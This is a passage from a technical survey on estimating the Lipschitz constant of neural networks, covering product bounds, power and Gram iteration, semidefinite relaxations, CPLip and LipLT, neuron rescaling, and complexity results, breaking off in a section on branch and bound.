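# Estimating the Lipschitz constant of large neural networks: approximation and decomposition methods and their accuracy

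## What the Lipschitz constant measures and why size is the difficulty

The Lipschitz constant of a neural network is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. If an image classifier has a Lipschitz constant of 10, any change to any image changes the classifier's output scores by at most ten times as much. The constant is named after Rudolf Lipschitz, a German mathematician who first wrote down such an inequality in 1864, in a study of Fourier series.

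Researchers became interested in the Lipschitz constant of neural networks after the discovery of adversarial examples, which differ from an ordinary image by a change too small to see but are misclassified by a trained network. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, recount that Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who named the phenomenon, also offered a first explanation. They treated the network as a chain of operations, bounded how far each one could stretch a perturbation, and found the bounds very large. The constant also matters when a network controls a machine, because it is an upper bound on the controller's gain. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a tight value can help prove that the feedback loop stays stable.

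Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, so for all but small networks researchers settle for a certified upper bound, a number they can prove is at least as large as the true constant. Methods whose bounds are closer to the true constant are usually limited to smaller networks.

### Distances, regions and norms

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a weight matrix, adds a vector of biases, and applies an activation function to every entry of the result; the last layer leaves the activation out. The entries of the layers in between are the hidden neurons. The most common activation function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves positive ones alone. For such a network f, the Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which

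‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y. This is the global constant. For the local constant, the inequality has to hold only for pairs inside a stated region, such as the ball around one image that Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, work with. The local constant is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller, because the steepest part of the network may lie far away from the image in question.

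The double bars denote a norm, a measure of a vector's length, and the Lipschitz constant depends on which norm is used. For the function x₁ + x₂, an input change of Euclidean length 1 (the square root of the sum of squares) moves the output by at most √2, about 1.41. In the maximum norm, which is the largest absolute change to any single entry, a change of size 1 can raise both inputs by 1 and so move the output by 2. In the norm that sums the absolute changes, a change of size 1 moves the output by at most 1.

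A bound for one norm implies a bound for another. Fazlyab and colleagues multiply a Euclidean bound by √n to cover maximum-norm changes to n inputs. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, that factor is 28. In *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022) judge such converted bounds too loose for practical use. Most of the literature uses the Euclidean norm, as do the formulas below unless otherwise stated.

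The Euclidean Lipschitz constant of a linear map x ↦ Wx is the spectral norm of the matrix W, which is its largest singular value. W maps the unit sphere to an ellipsoid, and the spectral norm is the length of the ellipsoid's longest half-axis. Adding a bias doesn't change the constant, because the bias cancels when one output is subtracted from another.

### One slope matrix for each activation pattern

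A ReLU network is linear in pieces. For a given input, each hidden neuron is either on (it receives a positive number and passes it along) or off (it outputs zero), and the list of these states is the activation pattern. As long as the pattern stays the same, the network acts as a linear map plus a constant. The matrix of that map is the Jacobian, which holds the rate of change of every output with respect to every input. Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan (2021), in *LipBaB*, write it as a product:

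J = W_L · D_(L−1) · W_(L−1) · … · D_1 · W_1

Here W_1 to W_L are the weight matrices of the L layers, and each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off, so multiplying by D sets the outputs of the off neurons to zero.

The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm that the Jacobian J reaches over all inputs. A straight line from x to y crosses finitely many linear pieces, and on each piece the output changes by at most the norm of that piece's Jacobian times the length of the segment inside it. Summed over all segments, the change is at most the largest norm times the distance from x to y. No smaller constant works, because inside the piece with the largest norm, a short step in the direction that J stretches most changes the output by exactly that norm times the step's length.

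Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, proved a general version of this for any pair of input and output norms. Their theorem also covers kinks, where some neuron receives exactly zero and the derivative does not exist. There they use weighted averages of the neighbouring Jacobians, and the norm of an average cannot exceed the largest norm among the Jacobians averaged. Software can return the wrong slope at a kink. For example, Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function, which has slope 1 everywhere, as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, returns a slope of 2 at x = 0 because it sets the slope of the ReLU at zero to 0.

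### Why the bound has to err upwards

A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest. The gap between the highest score and the runner-up is the margin. If the margin at some input is m, then no change to that input of Euclidean length less than

r = m / (√2 · L)

can alter the prediction. This r is the certified radius. The √2 comes from a worst case: a change of length r moves the vector of scores by at most L·r, and a movement of that length closes the gap fastest when the top score falls and the runner-up rises by equal amounts, each of them L·r/√2. The gap then shrinks by √2·L·r. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, obtain the same factor algebraically, and Brau and colleagues state the formula for other norms, where √2 gives way to a different constant (2 for the maximum norm).

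Suppose the margin is 2. With L = 10 the certified radius is 0.141, and with L = 20 it is 0.071. If the true constant is 10 and a method returns 20, the certified radius is halved, but the guarantee still holds. Underestimating L is worse. If the true constant is 20 and a method returns 10, the user believes that the prediction is safe out to 0.141, when a change of length 0.1 may flip it.

Sampling does not certify anything, because the constant is a maximum over all inputs and the steepest slope in any sample can only equal it or fall short. CLEVER extrapolates beyond the sample by fitting an extreme-value distribution to sampled gradient norms. Luo and colleagues describe its estimates as scalable and often tight, but note that it provides no formal certificate. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) requires any stand-in for the constant to be first a valid upper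 bound, and then as tight as possible.

Even with the exact constant, the certified radius can be smaller than the distance over which the prediction actually holds, because the formula assumes that the network is as steep around this input as it is anywhere and that the scores of the top two classes move in the most damaging combination. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes one remedy for the second assumption, which is to bound how fast the gap between two scores can change, separately for each pair of classes. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so a network that is confidently wrong about an image remains wrong throughout the certified ball.

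### Two networks with two neurons each

Two small networks show how upper bounds can overestimate the Lipschitz constant. Network A computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, and network B computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. Each has one input, two hidden neurons without biases, and one output, and they differ only in one sign in the last layer. Both functions have a maximum steepness of 1, so the true Lipschitz constant of each is 1.

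The product formula can be applied to every combination of on and off, whether or not an input can produce it. If d₁ and d₂ are the states of the two neurons (1 for on, 0 for off), the slope of A is d₁ − d₂ and the slope of B is d₁ + d₂.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs with this pattern | Slope of A | Slope of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x > 0 | 1 | 1 |
| off | on | x < 0 | −1 | 1 |
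| off | off | x = 0 only | 0 | 0 |
| on | on | none | 0 | 2 |

Wang and colleagues call the largest Jacobian norm over all patterns, whether or not any input produces them, the "formal global Lipschitz constant". It is 1 for Network A and 2 for Network B. The 2 comes from the last row, where x would have to be positive and negative at once. The formal constant is never smaller than the true one, and according to Wang and colleagues, most work on global bounds has actually studied the formal constant. *HiQ-Lip* (2025), a hybrid quantum-classical method, still aims to estimate it.

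The biases decide which patterns occur, but they do not appear in the product formula. If both neurons of Network B are given a bias of 1, the network computes ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x). Both neurons are then on between −1 and 1, where the slope is 2, so the true constant rises to 2 while the formal constant does not change. A method that uses only the weights can therefore never return less than 2 for Network B, because 2 is the right answer for the same weights with other biases. A local constant can be smaller than the global one. For inputs between 2 and 8, the shifted network has a slope of 1, half the global value.

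### How fast the patterns multiply

A network with n hidden neurons has 2ⁿ combinations of on and off neurons. Twenty neurons give about a million, and a hundred give about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

Often only a small share of the activation patterns can occur. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) describes a network with two inputs and six hidden neurons in which 7 of the 64 patterns occur. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) quotes a classical result for a single hidden layer of m neurons with n inputs and generic weights. The number of patterns that occur equals the number of ways to choose at most n of the m neurons. With 100 neurons and two inputs, that gives 5,051 patterns.

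But that figure is a little misleading for image networks. If the layer has no more neurons than inputs, the same count gives all 2ᵐ patterns. An image from MNIST, the standard handwritten-digit dataset, has 784 pixels, so a first layer of a hundred neurons can produce all of its patterns for almost any choice of weights. The impossible combinations appear in later layers, where the neurons no longer receive arbitrary inputs. For example, a second-layer neuron whose weights and bias are all negative never turns on, because the ReLUs in the first layer never output a negative number.

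For deeper networks with random weights, Hanin and Rolnick proved a depth-independent limit on the average number of patterns per unit volume of input space. They also counted the patterns on flat two-dimensional slices through the input space while networks trained on MNIST. The count began at about half the square of the number of neurons and changed little over 20 passes through the data. For three layers of 20 neurons, that is about 1,800 patterns out of 2⁶⁰ (roughly 10¹⁸) combinations. The full 784-dimensional space contains far more patterns than one slice. Stargalla and colleagues show that counting patterns exactly is intractable even with one hidden layer.

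### Three sources of looseness

Methods that scale avoid the enumeration but lose accuracy in three places. The formal constant differs from the true one because it uses unreachable patterns, as in Network B.

Convex relaxation adds a further gap. Even the formal constant is a maximum over exponentially many combinations, so researchers replace that search with a convex problem, in which every local optimum is also global. The usual choice is a semidefinite program (SDP), in which the unknowns enter a matrix linearly and the matrix must have no negative eigenvalue, so the quadratic expression it encodes is never negative. The simplest example is an SDP for the spectral norm of W. It finds the smallest t for which t·I − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalue, where I is the identity matrix and Wᵀ is the transpose of W. This t is the square of the spectral norm, because the condition is equivalent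 to ‖Wv‖² ≤ t·‖v‖² for every vector v.

LipSDP, the program of Fazlyab and colleagues, extends this idea to a whole network. It uses only one fact about each activation function, that when a neuron's input changes, its output changes by between 0 and 1 times as much. Such functions are called slope-restricted, and they include ReLU, tanh and sigmoid. The resulting bound covers everything that obeys the slope limits, including behaviour the actual network never shows. Satisfying the matrix constraint therefore proves a bound, but the program may fail to prove a smaller bound that is also true. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) also concludes that solving the program does not in general yield the Lipschitz constant. For networks with one hidden layer and one output, Wang and colleagues proved that the relaxation's bound is at most √(π/2), or about 1.25,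 times the formal constant. That theorem does not extend to deeper networks.

Large networks call for decomposition because the matrix in LipSDP has a row and a column for every input and every hidden neuron. With 784 inputs and 10,000 hidden neurons, it has about 116 million entries, many of them zero. Fazlyab and colleagues handle deep networks by cutting them into blocks, bounding each block and multiplying the bounds. This loses accuracy because it assumes that the earlier block's largest output change is also the change that the later block magnifies most, which need not be true. Cutting at every layer leaves only the product of the layers' spectral norms. This product bound takes little compute but is usually very loose. Methods are commonly compared by their normalised bound, which is the method's bound divided by the product bound for the same network. A value below 1 means the method's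 bound is tighter than the product bound.

Some ways of splitting the program lose less information. Xu and Sivaranjani break it into a sequence of small problems, one per layer, and pass a matrix from each to the next, which preserves information about directions. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes several scalable methods as constructing structured feasible points of the full program, meaning that they pick values for the unknowns that satisfy the constraint without searching for the best ones. The bound is still valid, but it may be larger than the one a full solution would give.

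The two small networks help distinguish these losses. For Network A, the formal and true constants are both 1, so any excess over 1 in a method's result must come from relaxation or decomposition. For Network B, 2 is the best result possible for a method that ignores the biases.

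## Multiplying the norms of the layers

The product bound, which multiplies the spectral norms of all the layers, follows from how Lipschitz constants combine when functions are composed. Suppose a function g magnifies changes by a factor of at most L₁ and a function h by at most L₂. If two inputs are a distance d apart, their outputs from g are at most L₁·d apart, and applying h to those outputs gives results at most L₂·L₁·d apart. Applying g and then h therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most L₂·L₁, and the same argument extends to any number of functions.

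A feedforward network is such a chain. Multiplying by W and adding a bias has the Lipschitz constant ‖W‖, the spectral norm. The ReLU has the constant 1, as Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, show entry by entry: it never moves two numbers further apart, so it cannot increase the distance between two vectors either. For a network with K weight matrices, this gives

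L ≤ ‖W_K‖ · ‖W_(K−1)‖ · … · ‖W_1‖

The product is 2 for both Network A and Network B. Their first matrix is the column (1, −1), and their second is the row (1, 1) for A and (1, −1) for B, all with norm √2. No method that ignores the biases can prove a smaller bound for B, but the formal constant of A is 1, so the product bound for A is twice as large as it needs to be.

For classifiers, Tobler and colleagues get a separate bound for each pair of classes by replacing ‖W_K‖ with the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last matrix.

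*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) calls the product bound arguably the most popular one for large networks. It needs one norm per layer, and a program can process the layers one at a time.

### Power iteration and its direction of error

Finding the spectral norm ‖W‖ of an n-by-n matrix W directly takes on the order of n³ operations. The usual shortcut is power iteration, which takes about n² operations per step, as *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) explains. It starts with a random vector b of length 1. Each step multiplies b by W and then by Wᵀ, and scales the result back to length 1. The length of Wb is the current estimate of ‖W‖.

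Power iteration works because each step multiplies the component of b along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the component with the largest singular value comes to dominate. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the two largest singular values, the other components shrink relative to the dominant one by a factor of about (σ₂/σ₁)² per step. Luo and colleagues add that power iteration is differentiable, so training can reduce the norms by gradient descent.

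Each estimate from power iteration is the amount that W stretches one particular vector, while the spectral norm is the largest stretch over all vectors. The estimates therefore approach the norm from below, and stopping early gives one that is too small. These errors compound across layers. If each of ten estimates is 1% too low, their product is about 10% too low and the certified radius about 11% too large.

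Gram iteration approaches from above. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) introduced it for convolutions, but it works for any matrix. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Replacing W by WᵀW squares every singular value, so the largest pulls away from the others and the Frobenius norm comes closer to the spectral norm. After n such squarings, taking the square root n times undoes them and leaves an upper bound on ‖W‖. Each squaring is a full matrix product, with a cost of order n³. For a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, whose spectral norm is 2, the two methods give:

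| Steps | Power iteration, starting from equal parts of both directions | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

In practice, people mostly run power iteration until the estimate stops changing. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, tried between one and ten steps per training update, and for their final results iterated to a tolerance of 10⁻⁵. This is sensible, but it doesn't prove that the estimate has reached the largest singular value. If b starts with almost no component along the top singular direction, the estimate can stay near a smaller singular value long enough to look converged.

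Implementation errors can be far worse. Tobler and colleagues found a bug in the certifier of Leino and colleagues that affected layers with small weights. They trained an MNIST network with no special robustness, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last. This leaves the true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged, but the software began to return tiny values for it. It certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust to changes of length 1.58. Tobler and colleagues then found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images.

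### Rounding errors

Tobler and colleagues avoided such failures by writing a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and computing with exact fractions. But computing the norm of the input layer took tens of hours for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Toby Murray instead ran Gram iteration in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, tracked the largest rounding error each step could have made, and added it to the result. He proved that the outcome never falls below the true norm. The computation for the whole CIFAR-10 network took 19.5 seconds, and on the three image networks he compared, the bounds matched the exact ones to within a few parts in 10¹¹.

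A second problem remains even when the constant is correct, because the network itself runs in floating point. Rounding can change its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the program that runs has no Lipschitz constant. This hardly matters for three normally trained image classifiers, for which Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, and none for real test images at the usual radii.

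Someone who controls the weights can use rounding error to make certificates wrong. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and a compensating bias to the output. In exact arithmetic these nearly cancel, and the product bound doesn't contain the biases, so the certificates barely change. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large intermediate numbers cause large rounding errors. The tampered network kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the exact-fraction certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that radius that the network classified differently. Murray refuted 370 certificates on CIFAR-10 in the same way.

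To fix this, Murray bounds the network's rounding error separately and requires the margin to cover that too. On the untampered MNIST network, the share of certified test images falls only from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10 it falls from 46.12% to 18.90%, although using measurements from a 64-bit run of the network raises it to 32.95%.

### Why the product is often far too large

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, by Simon Kuang and colleagues, cites published experiments in which the product bound was loose by factors from about 100 to more than 10²⁰. This looseness has several causes.

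One limitation of the bound is that it uses too little information about the activation function. Syed and Hu point out that it holds for every activation with a Lipschitz constant of 1, including the absolute value. If the absolute value replaces the ReLU in Network A, the network computes |x| + |−x| = 2|x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 2. A method therefore has to use the fact that the slope of the ReLU is never negative to get a bound below 2 for Network A.

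The product bound can also be loose because successive layers may stretch different directions most. For example, suppose two linear layers have diagonal matrices, the first with entries 10 and 0.1 and the second with entries 0.1 and 10. Each has norm 10, so the product bound is 100, but the true constant is 1 because the second layer undoes the first.

Dead neurons are ReLU neurons that no input can turn on. Kuang and colleagues give the example

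y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y)

The product bound is 1,000,000, but the true constant is 0 because y is never negative and so z is always 0. The formal constant is also 1,000,000, so a better treatment of the matrices alone would not tighten the bound.

Biases can have an equally large effect. Another of their constructions has one input and d hidden neurons that enter the output with alternating signs, and its product bound is d. If all biases are equal, the neurons cancel and the output is constant. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, the slope reaches d/2. With 100 neurons, the product bound is 100 in both cases, but the true constant is 0 with equal biases and 50 with alternating biases.

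### Rescaling the neurons

Kuang and colleagues also describe how poorly scaled neurons loosen the bound, a problem that a user can largely remove. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor and divide its outgoing weights by that factor without changing the function the network computes. The spectral norms do change, however, and a bad choice of factors can make the product bound arbitrarily large.

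A ReLU network with one input, two hidden neurons, one output and no biases might have incoming weights of 10 and 1 and outgoing weights of 1 and 10, respectively. It computes 20·ReLU(x), so its Lipschitz constant is 20. Both weight matrices have norm √101, which gives a product bound of 101. Rescaling the neurons so that all four weights equal √10 leaves the function unchanged but reduces each norm to √20 and the product bound to the exact value of 20.

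A bound for the rescaled network also holds for the original, since the two are the same function. Rescaling also works for tanh and other activations with slopes between 0 and 1, even though it changes the function. In the product formula for the Jacobian, the activation slopes form diagonal matrices, which commute with the diagonal matrices of scaling factors. The scaling factors therefore cancel in the Jacobian but still change the norms of the individual weight matrices.

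Kuang and colleagues tested this on an MNIST network with three weight matrices and 100 neurons in each hidden layer. They searched for the best factors with a standard optimiser and compared the result with ECLipsE, a method that solves one small semidefinite program per layer.

| Method | Bound | Normalised bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 26.78 | 1 | not reported |
| Product bound after rescaling | 21.94 | 0.82 | 31 s |
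| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 0.67 | 4 min 46 s |

Rescaling alone achieved 54% of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time. Kuang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the advantage of semidefinite programming here comes from finding good scales. They tested only one small network, and call this a tabletop experiment. They add that the gap almost disappears for networks trained with an adaptive optimiser, but give no figures. Rescaling can't fix every loose bound. For Networks A and B, the product bound is already at its minimum over all rescalings, and it is still 2.

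### Can training make the product bound tight?

Kuang and colleagues also argue that the product bound is loose partly because of how people train networks. They consider a deep network without activation functions whose matrices multiply to the identity, so its true constant is 1. They prove that the product bound equals 1 exactly when each matrix stretches all directions by the same factor, and that minimising the bound leads to such matrices. Large networks have many settings of the weights that compute nearly the same function. They reason that penalising the product bound during training can therefore move the weights towards a setting where the bound is tight, with little loss of fit.

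The proof covers only linear networks, and the evidence for other networks is indirect. Kuang and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with a penalty that kept the product bound below a fixed limit, and compared their training loss with that of four architectures designed to guarantee the same limit through semidefinite conditions. If the product bound stayed very loose, the penalised networks would have true Lipschitz constants far below the limit and should fit the data worse. Their own architecture, which replaces the ReLU with a cosine and a sine, had the lowest loss at seven of ten limits between 10 and 100.

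Ordinary ReLU networks trained with the penalty had mixed results. They beat all four competing methods at the three loosest limits, but at a limit of 10 their loss was about ten times that of the best competing method. In a second experiment, networks had to compress and reconstruct digits with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and the penalised ReLU networks did no better than principal component analysis, a classical linear method. Test accuracy in the first experiment was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and limit, so the differences in loss had little practical effect.

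Murray's results suggest that some looseness remains after such training. His CIFAR-10 classifier was trained with a penalty on a product-type bound, yet for 20.5% of test images the exact-arithmetic check could not certify the prediction and attacks could not change it. He takes this as a sign that the global bound is loose. The argument also doesn't help someone who must analyse an already trained network that may not be altered.

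### Splitting the activation in two

For a finished network, one can improve on the product by using the lower limit on the activation's slope. Any activation φ with slopes between 0 and 1 has the form

φ(z) = ½z + ½q(z)

where q has slopes between −1 and 1, and so a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. For the ReLU, q is the absolute value. A network with one hidden layer then becomes the sum of two parts (leaving out the biases, which do not affect the bound):

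W₂φ(W₁x) = ½W₂W₁x + ½W₂q(W₁x)

The first part is linear, with constant ½‖W₂W₁‖. The composition rule gives ½‖W₂‖‖W₁‖ for the second. Adding them yields the bound

L ≤ (‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖) / 2

This bound is never larger than the product bound, because ‖W₂W₁‖ is at most ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖. It can be smaller because multiplying the matrices before taking the norm lets opposing weights cancel. In Network A they cancel completely, so W₂W₁ is 1 − 1 = 0 and the bound is (0 + 2)/2 = 1, which is the true constant. In Network B, W₂W₁ is 1 + 1 = 2, so the bound stays at 2.

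Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, extended this to any depth. Their bound goes by the name CPLip. For three weight matrices it is

¼ (‖W₃W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃W₂‖‖W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖‖W₂‖‖W₁‖)

At each hidden layer, taking the linear half of the activation joins the matrices on either side into one product, while taking the remainder q keeps them separate. CPLip is the average over all combinations of these choices.

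Combettes and Pesquet proved that CPLip lies between the formal constant and the product bound. They also showed that if no weight is negative, the norm of the full matrix product, ‖W₃W₂W₁‖, is a valid bound. They then tested CPLip on 1,000 random networks with layers of 8, 10, 6 and 3 entries. On average, CPLip was 0.67 times the product bound, and the formal constant was 0.45 times the product bound. On these very small networks, CPLip therefore closed about 60% of the gap between the product bound and the formal constant.

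### A recursion for the same sum

The number of terms in CPLip doubles with every hidden layer. Three weight matrices give 4 terms, 11 give 1,024, and 31 give more than a billion. Many of these terms share factors, however, and sorting them by the position of the last cut removes the repetition. Write θ_k for the bound on the first k layers. Then

θ₁ = ‖W₁‖

θ₂ = ½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖θ₁

θ₃ = ¼‖W₃W₂W₁‖ + ¼‖W₃W₂‖θ₁ + ½‖W₃‖θ₂

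Substituting θ₁ and θ₂ into the last line gives the four terms above. The recursion uses one norm for each run of consecutive matrices, so K matrices require K(K + 1)/2 norms, or 496 for 31 matrices.

This is the core of LipLT, a method developed in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023). "LT" stands for loop transformation, a control theory term for subtracting a linear part from a nonlinear function. Combettes and Pesquet had already stated a recursion for the same sum in their 2019 paper, so LipLT gives the same number as CPLip for plain feedforward ReLU networks. The 2023 paper adds a version for layers with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and a parallel GPU implementation fast enough to use during training.

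Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues trained convolutional networks with LipLT in the loss function and then computed both bounds. The numbers below are √2 times each bound, the form used in the formula for the certified radius. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset | Layers | Product bound × √2 | LipLT × √2 | Normalised bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 2,759.63 | 419.83 | 0.15 |
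| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 139.75 | 23.43 | 0.17 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10 | 2,057.00 | 60.37 | 0.03 |

On MNIST, computing a separate bound for each pair of classes lowered the average bound further, to 64.10 with LipLT and 266.08 with the product bound. At a radius of 1.58, LipLT certified 63.37% of the MNIST test images as correct and robust, while the product bound certified barely 1%, too few to be useful. The comparison favours LipLT because training pushed down LipLT's bound and not the product bound, so the improvement on ordinary networks may be smaller.

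LipLT can tighten the product bound only to a limited extent, because one of its terms is always that bound divided by 2^(K−1). With three weight matrices, its estimate is therefore at least a quarter of the product bound. For the dead-neuron example, LipLT returns 1,000,000, the same as the product bound. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues acknowledge that LipLT is less accurate than LipSDP, though LipLT handles much larger networks.

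LipLT is also sensitive to the scale of the neurons. For the network that computes 20·ReLU(x) with weights of 10 and 1, it gives (20 + 101)/2 = 60.5, about three times the true constant of 20. Rescaling the two neurons first lowers the estimate to 20.

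## Exact computation and its limits

The product bound and LipLT are fast, but their results can exceed the true constant by an unknown amount. Exact methods compute the true constant by searching through the activation patterns. They finish only for networks with a few dozen hidden neurons, and results from complexity theory suggest that no algorithm will do much better on every network.

### How hard the problem is

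Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that it is NP-hard to decide from the two weight matrices of a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases whether its Euclidean Lipschitz constant is at most a given number ℓ. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide this for every such network in time polynomial in the network's size. They showed that such an algorithm could also minimise concave quadratic functions over a hypercube, which is known to be NP-hard.

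Assuming the exponential time hypothesis, Jordan and Dimakis showed that even approximating the Lipschitz constant is hard for the maximum norm and the norm that sums absolute changes. Under this standard but unproved hypothesis, solving 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, takes exponential time. If N is the size of the network's description, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of N^(1−c) of the true constant, for any c above 0.

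The proof turns a graph into a network with two hidden layers and one input per vertex. Each vertex's neuron in the second hidden layer turns on only when the vertex's own input is close to 1 or higher and all its neighbours' inputs are close to −1 or lower, so the neurons of two neighbouring vertices are never on together. Each neuron that is on can add at most 1 to the size of the gradient, and some input makes all the neurons for the largest set of vertices with no edges between them add 1 at once. The Lipschitz constant therefore equals the size of that set, which is known to be hard to approximate.

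Any fast method must be far off on some networks, but it may still be accurate on the networks people actually train.

### Does a low input dimension help?

These proofs use networks with many inputs, but a network that controls a machine may have only a few. For a fixed number of inputs d, an exact algorithm can list all the linear pieces and compute the norm of each Jacobian in polynomial time. Froese and colleagues bound the number of pieces layer by layer. A first hidden layer of n neurons cuts the input space into O(n^d) pieces, and each further hidden layer can cut every piece into O(n^d) smaller ones, so a network with h hidden layers has O(n^(hd)) pieces.

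Because d is in the exponent, this quickly becomes impractical. With ten inputs, a single hidden layer of 100 neurons already has about 19 trillion patterns. A better algorithm would run in time g(d) · poly(N), where g can be any function and the degree of the polynomial does not depend on d. Problems with such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that computing the Lipschitz constant is W[1]-hard in the input dimension d, even with one hidden layer. Most complexity theorists believe that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable. The result covers the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Under the exponential time hypothesis, the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to d, so enumerating the network's linear pieces is essentially optimal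 in the worst case.

The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose nodes each have one of k colours contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. The corresponding network needs only k + 1 inputs, however large the graph is, and its Lipschitz constant is higher if such a group exists.

For networks with two hidden layers, even approximating the Lipschitz constant within any fixed factor is W[1]-hard. Froese and colleagues show this by taking a network with one hidden layer and passing its output through one more ReLU. If the original output is never positive, the new network outputs zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise, its Lipschitz constant is positive. An approximation within any factor would distinguish these two cases and so determine whether the original output is ever positive, which is already W[1]-hard to decide.

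They also found easier cases among input-convex networks, in which all weights after the first layer are non-negative, so the function is convex. When the norm sums absolute changes, 2d linear programs give the exact constant in polynomial time. The maximum norm requires 2^d linear programs, which is practical for small d. They did not resolve the case of the Euclidean norm.

### Convex networks in the Euclidean norm

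Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, settled the Euclidean case in August 2026. They consider networks with one hidden layer, no biases and every output weight equal to 1:

f(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + … + ReLU(a_n·x)

The Lipschitz constant of such a network is the length of the longest vector formed by adding some of the weight vectors a₁ to a_n. Network A has this form, with weight vectors 1 and −1. The possible sums are 0, 1 and −1, so its constant is 1.

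Each sum is the Jacobian of one activation pattern, so the formula maximizes over all 2ⁿ patterns, including any that no input produces. If z is the longest sum, every non-zero vector in it must point partly along z, or removing that vector would lengthen the sum. Every non-zero vector left out must point partly against z, or adding it would lengthen the sum. The input x = z therefore turns on the neurons that produce this sum. The formal and true constants are thus equal for these networks, and the only difficulty is the number of combinations.

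Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved that deciding whether a network's Lipschitz constant reaches a given threshold is NP-complete and W[1]-hard in d, even if the weights are whole numbers and each neuron has at most nine inputs. They also proved that no deterministic algorithm can approximate the constant within a factor of 1 + ε in time g(d) · poly(N, 1/ε), unless all W[1] problems are fixed-parameter tractable.

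When the dimension d is low, the Lipschitz constant can still be approximated to a fixed accuracy. One algorithm covers the unit sphere with a fine grid of directions. For each direction u, it adds up the weight vectors that have a positive dot product with u, then keeps the longest sum. With a fine enough grid, the length of this sum is at most a factor of 1 + ε below the true constant, so multiplying it by 1 + ε gives a certified upper bound. The number of directions grows like (1/ε)^O(d), and the accuracy theorem shows that some growth of this kind is unavoidable.

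### Branch and bound

Branch and bound can find the exact constant without visiting every pattern. It divides the inputs into regions, computes an upper bound for each, and concentrates on the region with the highest bound. LipBaB, the algorithm of Bhowmick and colleagues, works as follows for a box of inputs:

1. Compute a range for the number each neuron receives over the whole box. If the range is entirely positive, the neuron is on. If it is entirely negative, the neuron is off. Otherwise the neuron is undecided. For the global constant, every neuron starts undecided.
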